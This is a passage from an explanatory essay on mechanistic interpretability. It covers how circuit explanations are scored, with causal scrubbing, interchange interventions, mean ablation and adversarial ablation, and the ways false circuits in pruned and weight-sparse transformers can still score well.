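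The MIB benchmark has two metrics, both computed across circuits of different sizes. The circuit performance ratio rewards scores above 100%, while the circuit–model distance penalises them. In the example with P, Q and R, suppose that two search methods both find P first, but one adds Q next and the other adds R. If each part counts as a third of the network, the results are as follows.

| Order of parts | Scores with 0, 1, 2 and 3 parts | Performance ratio (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
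|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 0%, 100%, 133%, 100% | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| P, R, Q | 0%, 100%, 67%, 100% | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The method that finds the helpful part first scores better on the performance ratio. Both methods score the same on the distance, which makes sense if the aim is to explain the whole mechanism, because Q and R have effects of the same size. *MIB* found a similar difference between real methods. One method, which learns which connections to keep by preserving the network's behaviour, was close to the best on distance but less competitive on the performance ratio.

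Penalising scores above 100% reveals that the explanation naming P and Q is incomplete, but not that the one naming only P is. P alone scores exactly 100%, so adding either Q or R moves the score away from 100%. A researcher who added one part at a time and stopped when the score moved away from 100% would never find Q or R. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about scores on single inputs, where adding connections can move a circuit's output away from the network's even as the circuit's overall function becomes more like the network's. Testing a circuit on many inputs usually helps, but not when the omitted contributions cancel on every input.

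### Requiring the explanation to predict the rise

Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to an explanation, choosing whichever details change the score most. If the explanation already covers everything that matters, no addition should change the score much. An explanation that names only P would fail, because the adversary could add Q and raise the logit difference to 4, or add R and lower it to 2. The main obstacle is that no one has solved how to combine explanations that redraw the network in incompatible ways.

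A more direct approach is to check what the explanation predicts for the ablation that raised the score. Copy suppression predicts that ablating the head will help where repeating an earlier word is right and do harm where it is wrong. A rise on the name task therefore supports the explanation, as does a higher loss on text where the model would wrongly repeat a word without the head. Nguyen and colleagues chose heads for their effect on accuracy and made no claim about what the heads compute, so the gains they found don't support any such explanation.

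Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested an explanation that predicts a higher task score after ablation. They gave Google's Gemma 2 model sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by a new sum to complete. After 16 such examples, the model's answer was one too high 86% of the time. According to Ye and colleagues, the model's early layers compute the ordinary sum, and six later heads carry the add-one rule from the examples to the new sum. If this is right, ablating those six heads should make the model answer with the ordinary sum.

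They replaced the heads' outputs with the outputs from prompts in which all the examples were correct. The model then gave the ordinary sum every time, so its accuracy rose from at most 14% to 100% when measured against ordinary arithmetic and fell from 86% to 0% on the off-by-one task. Ablating six random heads had little effect on either score. The rise is more informative than the fall, because many kinds of damage could stop the model from adding one, but few would leave it giving the ordinary sum every time.

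The ablation may have done more than remove the instruction to add one, because the replacement activations came from prompts with correct sums and could have carried a signal to add nothing. But a second experiment supports the proposed role of the heads without relying on a replacement. Ye and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "2=2, 3=?", where the expected answer is 3, and added the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones to its residual stream. Each head had a different effect. For instance, one raised the logit of the input plus one, while another lowered the logit of the input. Together, the outputs shifted the model's preference towards the next number up.

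## Can a false explanation predict the ablated outputs correctly?

A correct prediction supports an explanation only if a false explanation would probably have got it wrong. This is hard to check in a language model, because nobody knows the true mechanism. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, therefore tested causal scrubbing on small computational graphs they had written themselves. They knew which explanations of these graphs were true, so they could check how the method scored true and false ones.

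### Twenty-four orders of addition

Their first graph adds four digits in a fixed order, ((first + second) + third) + fourth. On [4, 9, 6, 1], its running totals are 13, 19 and 20. The researchers wrote 24 explanations, one for each order of adding the four digits. All 24 predict the right answer on every input, so running the graph normally can't distinguish them.

Causal scrubbing could distinguish the true explanations from the false ones. Two of the explanations are true, because the order inside the innermost bracket makes no difference, and both had an average squared error of about 0. The false explanations had higher errors, which increased with the number of steps they got wrong. Shuffling the outputs gave an average squared error of 68.2.

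One false explanation is that the first step adds the first and third digits. On [4, 9, 6, 1], those sum to 10, so the algorithm may take the step's activation from any input where they also sum to 10, such as [3, 2, 7, 5]. But the step adds the first two digits, so the swap replaces 13 with 5. If nothing else changed, the graph would output 12 instead of 20.

The test had two advantages here. The explanations specified every running total, and the graph never made a mistake, so a harmful swap could only raise the loss.

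### Errors that cancel

Scheurer and colleagues then built a network that receives two bits and should compute their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. The network is often wrong because it always returns the first bit. They tested the explanation that it returns the second bit, so causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and draws the first at random.

| Input | Right answer | Intact output | Second bit | Error, intact | Average error, scrubbed |
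|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing makes the network worse on two inputs and better on the other two, and these changes cancel out, so the average stays the same. A single ordinary run would refute the explanation, because on input 01 the network returns 0 but the second bit is 1. Causal scrubbing does not detect the error because it uses the explanation only to choose swaps and never compares the explanation's output with the network's.

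Scheurer and colleagues give the loss recovered as 100%, but strictly it is undefined. The network does no better than chance, so it has no performance to explain. Shuffling its outputs also gives a loss of 0.5, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Their second example doesn't have this problem. The network receives a list of digits from 0 to 9, followed by either +1 or −1. It should return the sum of the whole list, but its answer is always 2 too high. For [4, 9, 6, −1], it returns 20 instead of 18. According to the false explanation, the network ignores the last number, so causal scrubbing draws that number at random.

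| Last number in the reference input | Last number after the swap | Share of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 25% | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 |

The average error under ablation is 2.0, the same as for the intact network. Shuffled outputs have an error of 6.0, so the loss recovered is (6 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2), or 100%. The explanation gets this score even though it leaves out an input that affects every answer.

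The exact match depends on measuring error by its absolute size. The average squared error would rise from 4 to 6, because squaring gives more weight to the errors of 4. But shuffled outputs would have a squared error of about 55.5, so the loss recovered would still be 96%.

### Why a network that is often wrong leaves more room

If a network makes no mistakes, scrubbing can't improve any of its answers, so nothing can offset the damage from a bad swap. Without the extra 2, the adding network would have an error of 0, and drawing the last number at random would raise it to 1.

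For yes-or-no questions, there is a simple limit. If the share of right answers stays the same, scrubbing must have corrected as many answers as it spoiled, and it can't correct more wrong answers than there are. Therefore

share of answers that can change without changing accuracy ≤ 2 × error rate of the intact network

The XOR network is wrong half the time, so every answer could change without affecting its accuracy. The faulty toy network is wrong on 8.4% of inputs, so at most 16.8% of its answers could change this way. Resampling C changed 15.1% of the answers, which is close to that limit. The parenthesis checker is wrong on only 0.01% of random strings, so its limit is 0.02%. A language model predicting ordinary text is often wrong about the next token, so many more of its predictions could change without affecting its accuracy.

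Scheurer and colleagues recommend caution with networks that do poorly on the task. They built their examples by hand and make no claim about how often cancellation occurs in trained networks.

### The same function computed differently

In a milder failure, an explanation gives the right result for a part but the wrong method. Scheurer and colleagues wrote a graph that receives two numbers from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/first < 1/second. They tested the explanation that it checks whether first > second. The two checks always agree for positive numbers, and the scrubbed loss was 0.

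Causal scrubbing tests only which inputs a part treats alike, so a part described as "sorting the list" could use any sorting algorithm. In the discussion under their post, Shlegeris pointed out that a more detailed explanation can remove this ambiguity. If the explanation describes one sorting algorithm step by step and the network uses another, swaps at the intermediate steps should worsen the network's performance. This works for the 24 orders of addition, which all compute the same sum.

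Adding detail to an explanation doesn't always expose its errors. A more detailed explanation could split the comparison into three steps, in which one part outputs the first number, another outputs the second, and a third compares them. This is false, because the first two parts actually output 1/first and 1/second. But two inputs share a value of 1/first exactly when they share the first number, and likewise for the second, so the permitted swaps are the same and the explanation still passes the test.

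This matters when the inputs change. For −1 and 2, the graph outputs yes because −1 is less than ½, but the explanation predicts no because −1 is not greater than 2. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an explanation is only as reassuring as "the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

### Properties that coincide in the data

An explanation can also be wrong about which property the network uses, and causal scrubbing can't detect this error if the wrong property and the right one always occur together in the data. For example, a network might detect questions by their question marks, while the explanation is that it detects them by their grammar.

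Redwood Research notes that a strong correlation is enough to make such a mistake hard to detect. Let q be the share of sentences on which the two properties agree, and suppose each property is present in half the sentences. If the loss is the share of sentences on which the network's output fails to match the presence of a question mark, the false explanation has

loss recovered = (2q − 1)²

It recovers 81% with 95% agreement and 96% with 99% agreement. The remedy is to add sentences that have only one of the two properties, such as "is it raining" without a question mark.

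Checking individual outputs would help with cancellation, because the outputs do change and the average hides this evidence against the explanation. It wouldn't help when the properties coincide perfectly, because the swaps don't change any output. It wouldn't help with the reciprocals either.

### Average loss or agreement?

Several readers of the post therefore asked why causal scrubbing compares average losses at all. One proposed measuring how far the scrubbed network's output is from the intact network's on each input, then averaging those distances. A distance can't be negative, so the average is zero only if every output is the same. In the XOR example, half the outputs change. In the adding example, half of them change by 2. (Agreement still can't detect omitted parts with opposite constant effects.)

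Shlegeris repeated Redwood Research's objection that this penalises an explanation for failing to reproduce noise. He might want to know why a model does well on test data, to predict whether it will do well on other data. If part of the model's output is random interference between features, an explanation that leaves out the interference may still be good enough for that.

A second adding network has no constant offset, but its output is too high or too low by 1, in a pattern too haphazard to be worth describing. The explanation is that the network adds the numbers and the rest is noise, so causal scrubbing takes the noise from another input.

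| | Offset network, false explanation | Noisy network, true explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, intact | 2 | 1 |
| Average error, scrubbed | 2 | 1 |
| Share of outputs that change | 50% | 50% |
| Size of each change | 2 | 2 |
| Share of runs in which the size of the error changes | 50% | 0% |

Both explanations pass the test of average loss, and both get the same poor score on agreement. Only the last row distinguishes them. It uses the loss on each input, a compromise that Scheurer and colleagues recommend, and they report that researchers at Redwood had started using it. The compromise works perfectly here only because the noise always has the same size. If the size varied, the losses on single inputs would change under the true explanation too.

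The critic who had proposed the distance measure didn't accept the objection about noise. The critic argued that if someone claims a part computes one function, and it computes that function plus something else, the claim is wrong and a measure should show it. Otherwise, researchers could dismiss any shortcoming as noise. The extra computation may also matter on other data. For example, a network might contain remnants of memorised answers that don't affect the average loss on the test data but ruin its performance elsewhere.

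That last point is a problem for Shlegeris, because predicting performance on new data was his reason for preferring the average. Still, he is right that nobody needs to explain every fluctuation. Agreement is the more relevant measure for claims about what a network computes, but if the score is low, we would still have to check whether the explanation omitted noise or something systematic.

### Letting an opponent choose the swaps

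Another response is to keep the average loss but let an opponent influence the swaps. Redwood Research suggested letting the opponent refine the explanation by adding details, while Shlegeris suggested letting the opponent pick the worst permitted swaps. Shlegeris thought the two were equivalent, but another commenter pointed out that an opponent who picks the swaps could replace every input in a group with the same one, which no refinement can do.

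The two examples of cancellation show that the difference matters.

| Average error | XOR network | Offset network |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.5 | 2 |
| Random permitted swaps | 0.5 | 2 |
| Worst refinement | 0.75 | 2 |
| Worst single replacement for each group | 0.5 | 3 |
| Worst swap for each input | 1 | 3 |

In the XOR case, the opponent can add that the first bit matters when the second is 1. The network then runs normally on 01 and 11, where it is always wrong, while random swaps still spoil half its answers on 00 and 10. In the offset case, adding distinctions doesn't help the opponent, because swaps that raise the last number remain as common as swaps that lower it. Always replacing the last number with +1 reveals the mistake, because the error becomes 2 or 4 instead of averaging 2. But using a single replacement for each group fails in the XOR case, where each group contains one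 input with the answer 0 and one with the answer 1.

An opponent who picks the worst swap for each input catches both mistakes, but may also reject true explanations. Suppose a network adds correctly 99% of the time and gives an answer that is 5 too high the other 1%, for no reason anyone can describe. Its average error is 0.05. If the explanation treats this error as noise, the opponent can swap it in on every input and raise the average to 5. One of the post's authors also expected the worst case to give less information about how wrong an explanation is.

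Redwood Research doubts that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation, and suspects that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it quickly in all cases. Redwood regards explanations as arguments that later arguments can overturn, unlike mathematical proofs.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a related test to a different kind of explanation. It divides a model's weights into components and estimates which ones matter on each input. Each component has a mask, where 1 leaves it intact and 0 removes it. Important components must keep a mask of 1, while unimportant ones may take any value from 0 to 1. No permitted combination of masks should substantially change the output, which is a much stricter requirement than when all unimportant components are simply removed together. Nobody can try every combination, so an optimiser adjusts the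 masks to make the error as large as possible.

Choosing ablation masks adversarially prevents two omitted components from hiding each other's effects, because the search can remove one and leave the other. To keep the search from exploiting noise, a researcher can require one set of masks for a whole batch of inputs, so the masks can't be tailored to each input.

An opponent can search for bad inputs instead of bad swaps. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model under resample ablation. The circuits for the name task and for completing Python documentation failed to behave like the model on these inputs.

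### How many explanations can pass?

Even without cancellation or noise, many explanations may fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts them in networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Its main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first tried every possible circuit, deleting all the neurons and connections outside it. Of these circuits, 85 gave the right answer on every test input. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both of its inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.3 counts as "on", but AND if the threshold is 0.7. Either reading can be part of a consistent account of the circuit. The 85 circuits had 45,543 such accounts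 in total, or about 536 each on average.

Méloux and colleagues next started from algorithms. XOR can be computed in different ways, for instance as "either bit but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent their intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Interchange interventions therefore couldn't determine which algorithm the network uses, even with perfect scores and a complete search.

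They repeated the counts on networks trained to compute various logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

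These counts overstate how many different explanations there are, because adding a connection that makes no difference to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit but hardly a new theory of the network. The success of two different algorithms is more troubling than the total number of perfect circuits.

The number of valid explanations to expect in a language model is also unclear. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are trained on far more tasks, which might reduce the number, but they are also far larger, which might increase it. Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and those layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

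Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for everything an explanation leaves out. They also consider no longer requiring a unique explanation, since physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make the same predictions. But the choice between rival explanations of a network can matter, because they may make different predictions about inputs or interventions that nobody has tried.

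### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The number of explanations that pass also depends on how freely a researcher may translate activations into an algorithm's variables. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as the change of axes learned by distributed alignment search. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network perfectly with any algorithm.

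A sufficiently powerful map can compute the algorithm itself. If a layer has a different activation for every input, the map can identify the input from the activation and assign whatever values the algorithm would compute from it. When an intervention changes one of those values, the map can select an activation that makes the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is then 100%, although the network may compute nothing resembling the algorithm.

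Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice by aligning language models with random weights to an algorithm for the name task. They reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. These models can't do the task, so the score can't be evidence that they use the algorithm. Restricting the maps to linear ones prevents the most extreme cases, but it may rule out true explanations if networks don't store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

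### A swap that works through an unused route

Linear maps can mislead too. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an illusion that can arise when researchers swap activations along a single direction. A network with three hidden parts shows how it works. On input x, the parts have the activations

H1 = x, H2 = 0, H3 = x

and the output is 2 × H2 + H3, which equals x. The information travels through H3. H1 also carries x, but no later part uses it. H2 could affect the output but is always 0, so its route is dormant.

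Now a researcher looks for x along the direction in which H1 and H2 rise together. The base input is 1 and the source is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The position along this direction is the average of H1 and H2, which is 0.5 for the base and 2.5 for the source. The swap moves the base to 2.5 by adding 2 to both H1 and H2, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the direction stored x. The same calculation works for every pair of inputs, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

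The swap used the difference in H1, which normally has no effect, to activate H2, which normally never varies. Copying both parts in full gives activations of (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. If H1 and H2 supplied x to the output, this larger swap should have worked at least as well as the smaller one.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) list the absence of such dormant routes among the assumptions behind swapping experiments, and argue that researchers should state and test these assumptions. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on its assumptions. Eight relied at least partly on a good score to support a causal claim, without clearly separating the score from the claim. The sample was small and hand-picked, so it doesn't show how common this practice is.

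Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who work on distributed alignment search, rejected much of the criticism. They argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept, and that the illusions found in practice came from how training and evaluation were done in the experiments. They also defended the method on practical grounds, which Méloux and colleagues summarise as the claim that an explanation it finds can still predict and control a model's behaviour.

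In the three-part network, this defence holds for anyone who wants to set the output, since they can do so by moving the activations along the direction. But someone who ablated H1 and H2 to stop the network from using x would fail, because x would still reach the output through H3.

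## Can a circuit selected for its score be trusted?

Researchers often find circuits with an automated search for a small set of parts that can do a task with the rest of the network ablated. They then report the circuit's task score as evidence that the circuit explains the network. But if the search nearly always finds a circuit with a good score, the score does little to distinguish a true circuit from a false one.

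Testing the circuit on new inputs of the same kind helps only if the search fit chance patterns in the original sample. A circuit that does the task by a different method from the network's will keep its score on the new inputs.

A search can even find a circuit for something the network doesn't do. Suppose 200 parts of a network respond to whether a name is male or female, and each also affects the choice between two unrelated words, "is" and "when". For male names, 100 of the parts each favour "is" by 0.2 logits, and the other 100 each favour "when" by 0.2. For female names, every effect is reversed. The effects cancel, so the network favours neither word. If male and female names are equally common, mean ablation reduces a part's effect to zero. A search can therefore keep 30 of the parts that favour "is" for male names and ablate the other 170. The circuit then favours "is" after male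 names and "when" after female ones by 6 logits, or odds of about 400 to 1.

Earlier studies of image recognition found that similar searches can get good performance even from networks with random weights. In an online discussion of this result, one reader objected that a search through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, yet we can still infer a screw's purpose from its shape. This is a fair point about manufactured screws, but it also means that finding a working circuit doesn't show that training put it there.

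### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes an attempt to make circuits small enough to understand completely. OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. After every training step, the procedure kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained.

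The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, it looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right token. These circuits are much finer-grained than sets of attention heads. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one channel through which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

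The search, called pruning, gives every node an adjustable number. If the number is positive, the node stays. Otherwise, the search freezes the node's activation at its average over the training data. An optimiser adjusts all these numbers to minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets the price of a node. The procedure then picks the number of nodes that just reaches the target loss. It also rescales and shifts the circuit's final logits to fit the task, and the team was unsure whether this is justified. A second optimiser tuned the settings of the search over 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

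The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Early in the network, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head finds the detected mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Across tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts code about equally well.

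### OpenAI's case for mean ablation

OpenAI's team responded to Redwood Research's objections to mean ablation by arguing that putting a network into an unnatural state matters only if the circuit depends on nodes that are supposed to be irrelevant. Even then, they argued, the unnatural state should hurt performance much more often than improve it, so the circuit should usually look worse than it is.

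The remaining risk was that the network normally depended on variation outside the circuit. To reduce this risk, the team ablated the circuit instead and left the rest of the network running. The loss rose sharply, so the rest of the network could not do the task without the circuit.

The team also preferred mean ablation to swapping activations between paired prompts. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping therefore preserves the name, so a circuit can score well without the nodes that copy the name. Mean ablation erases the name, so the circuit must include those nodes. In early experiments, swapping made good scores easier to reach but produced less satisfying circuits.

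The claim that unnatural states usually do harm is reasonable for an ablation that wasn't chosen for its score. But pruning compares very many ablations and keeps one that scores well, so it can find the rare ones that help. In the example with 200 parts, keeping 30 at random would typically give a preference of only about 1 logit, in either direction, whereas pruning gives a preference of 6 logits.

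The reverse test doesn't solve this problem. It shows that the intact network depends on the circuit's nodes, but those nodes might do something different once the rest of the network is ablated.

OpenAI's team acknowledges that its circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". The team tested whether activations with the same meaning are interchangeable by restricting every node in a circuit to two values. This preserved performance on some tasks but not all. In early experiments, good scores were also much harder to reach when irrelevant nodes took resampled values instead of their means. The team concluded that full confidence in the circuits would require some variant of causal scrubbing.

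### A replication that compared circuits with the intact network

In early 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The results, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits at a given loss, though on one of the three tasks only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. The circuits also looked interpretable, but the researcher found that several worked differently from the networks they came from.

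One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". The researcher then replaced the right answers with nonsense, using "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which the researcher equates with an accuracy above 95%. A similar loss on the real task took about 10 nodes. The score alone didn't reveal that the network doesn't do the nonsense task, but the difference in size is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that a very small circuit is harder to find when the network doesn't do the task.

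*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) turns this kind of comparison into a statistical test for sets of attention heads. The test repeats the whole search under the assumption that the labels within each pair of inputs are exchangeable, then checks whether the original score is unusually good compared with the scores from those searches. This accounts for the advantage gained by searching. A good result still doesn't show that the selected heads are the only ones that would work, or that they compute what researchers think they do.

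The replication also found a circuit for the real pronoun task that leaves out how the network finds the name. In the intact network, one attention head attends from the last token back to the name. The circuit includes this head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the nodes the head copies from respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

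Other nodes changed their role after pruning. In a simplified version of the name task, the model must continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". One node in the circuit detects whether the first name is female and, if so, lowers the logit of "him". In the intact network, the same node's activation at the end of the sentence doesn't depend on the first name. In the circuit for the third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, one node identifies questions. It doesn't do so in the intact network.

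This can happen because pruning preserves a node's weights but not its inputs. When the search freezes the nodes upstream, the remaining node receives different values and may respond to different things. Some changes are less serious than others. Another node's activation is negative for female names in the circuit and positive for male names in the intact network, but it is apparently higher for male names in both, so later nodes could use it in much the same way.

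### Same score, different rule

The simplified name task also showed how circuits with equally good scores can behave differently on other inputs. During pruning, the two names in a sentence always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore predict the pronoun that matches the first name, or the one that doesn't match the second. The two rules give the same answer on every such sentence, but different answers when both names have the same gender. For "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", where Leo and Alex are both men, the first-name rule gives "him" and the second-name rule gives "her".

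The intact network was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied on the second-name rule. The researcher pruned the network 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, as the second-name rule would.

When properties coincide in the data, any ablation test can give misleading results. Pruning makes this worse because it selects for the rule that needs the fewest nodes, even if the network relies on another. Testing on same-gender prompts immediately distinguishes the two rules, but only if researchers think to include such prompts.

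These results don't show how many of OpenAI's circuits have similar faults. The replication used smaller models and ordinary language instead of code. It also used zero ablation because this usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss. A commenter reported generally finding the opposite. In hindsight, the researcher thought mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, even though it would have needed about 100 nodes to match a pronoun to a name. The researcher therefore warned against judging methods only by how small a circuit they find at a given loss.

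### How normalisation can inflate a small signal

Layer normalisation, which also contributes to self-repair, may be part of the explanation. Pruning removes most of what the network normally writes to the residual stream, so the stream shrinks and the final normalisation magnifies what is left.

Suppose that many nodes together write 10 units in the direction that favours the right answer, in a stream of size 100. If normalisation divides by the stream's size and multiplies by 50, these contributions raise the right answer's logit by 5. A circuit that keeps a tenth of them writes only 1 unit, but if the stream has shrunk to size 5, that unit raises the logit by 10, twice as much as all the contributions did before.

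To prevent this, the researcher recorded the scaling factors in the intact network and used them in the pruned one. In the example, the circuit would then contribute only half a logit. Pruned circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, which suggests that the original circuits had benefited from the magnification. OpenAI's refitting of the final logits could have a similar effect, because it can also scale up a weak preference.

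Freezing the normalisation didn't reliably make the circuits more faithful. On same-gender prompts, the circuits did better in the larger of two sparse models but worse in the smaller one, which surprised the researcher. One possible reason is that the researcher tuned the settings only once for each model and task, so a lucky or unlucky choice would have affected all 100 runs.

### Ablating only some of the complement

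A commenter on the replication, who works on dividing a model's weights into components, had seen the same problem. In a large network, a search can nearly always find a set of nodes whose ablation effects cancel in the way the task requires. The commenter proposed ablating only part of the complement, chosen at random or by an adversary that tries to raise the loss. If the complement is irrelevant, it shouldn't matter which of its nodes are ablated.

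In the example with 200 parts, the complement of the false circuit contains 70 parts that favour the nonsense answer and 100 that oppose it. Ablating all of them leaves a preference of 6 logits for that answer. Ablating a random half instead leaves about 3 on average, so the circuit still looks good. An adversary would ablate only the 70, which gives 6 − 20 = −14 and shows that the circuit is false.

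*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports two searches for the weight components that lead a small language model to give "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The first search removed all the other components together, and the second removed random and adversarially chosen combinations of them.

| How the search removed other components | Components kept | Probability of "her", others removed together | Random removal | Adversarial removal |
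|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial combinations | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six components do better than the whole model, and they look even better under random removal. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost", a prompt the search never used. Only the adversarial test shows that the rest of the model matters. According to the researchers, the six components can promote "her" but can't suppress other pathways that would predict different words.

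The small circuit still gives a reasonable account of the main reasons for the prediction. Its components carry the information that a princess is female and that a verb like "lost" may precede a pronoun, and they match the strongest pathways in the larger circuit almost exactly. But the small circuit is a very poor guide to which parts of the network can be removed.

Removing everything outside a circuit at once can also hide the importance of a step inside it. The same model correctly closes the bracket in "< u , v >" with a probability of 0.547. Ablating one attention layer's output components at the last letter lowers this to 0.015. But when everything outside the circuit for this task is removed, the probability stays at about 1 even without those components. With adversarial removal, ablating them lowers the probability to 0.021, close to the result in the intact model.

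The researchers believe this problem affects much of the published work on finding circuits. Attribution graphs map how strongly parts of a model influence one another on a prompt. The replication's author expected them to be more faithful because the methods that prune them don't directly optimise the task loss. But other training objectives can also lead to unfaithful circuits. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines transcoders, simplified replacements for a network's layers that researchers use to build such graphs. In a toy model with a known mechanism, the transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same behaviour.

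### When the adversary is too strong

An adversary who picks ablations can reject a true explanation, just as an opponent who picks the worst swaps can. Suppose a faithful circuit favours the right answer by 6 logits, and 10,000 idle parts each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Together they typically shift the preference by about 1 logit, which leaves the answer unchanged. But an adversary who ablates the positive parts and keeps the 5,000 or so negative ones lowers the preference by about 50 logits, reversing the answer. Requiring the adversary to use the same ablations for every input in a batch helps only if the noise varies from input to input.

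The difference between noise and a real counterweight is partly one of degree. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that idle parts that an adversary can exploit are involved in the computation to some extent. Leaving them out may still be worthwhile, because the explanation becomes much shorter and fails only under very unusual ablations.

How many circuits pass depends on how thorough the adversarial search is. The researchers measured how far adversarial ablation of supposedly unimportant components moved their model's output probabilities from the original. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320 steps, compared with about 67 when they set all the weight matrices to zero. They suspect that a better division of the weights would be more robust, but they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness to require. They suggest considering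 which ablations someone would realistically want to perform.

Adversarial pruning also selects a circuit for the score it will be judged by, so it only partly solves the original problem. That score is harder to reach with a false circuit, but testing the circuit against a stronger adversary, or one that searches differently, would be a more independent check.

### What remains of the case for sparse training

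The replication's author criticized the pruning method and drew no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile. The finding that sparse models have smaller circuits mostly held up, but it relies on the same pruning method. The author proposed finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

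Sparse weights also have an advantage that doesn't depend on pruning. They guarantee that parts interact through only a few connections, as one of OpenAI's researchers explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, although such models take a lot of compute to train. The main components of the string-closing circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. A researcher could inspect the other 32 instead of relying on an ablation to show that they don't matter. This is harder for more complex tasks. A circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested has 283 connections from its main channels alone.

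*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* extends this approach by using a language model to help interpret individual weights across the full training distribution. This avoids judging a weight only by its role in one narrow task, which may differ from its role elsewhere.

The nested-list circuit also led to a successful prediction about the unpruned network. OpenAI's explanation is that the network detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding tokens. If so, a long list should dilute the signal and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned network did make this mistake on long lists, and the errors tracked the strength of the channel that was supposed to carry the average. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, so the failure alone might only mean that long lists are difficult. The link between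 the errors and the channel is better evidence for the explanation, and optimizing the pruning target did not guarantee that link.

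## Which controls make a good score informative?

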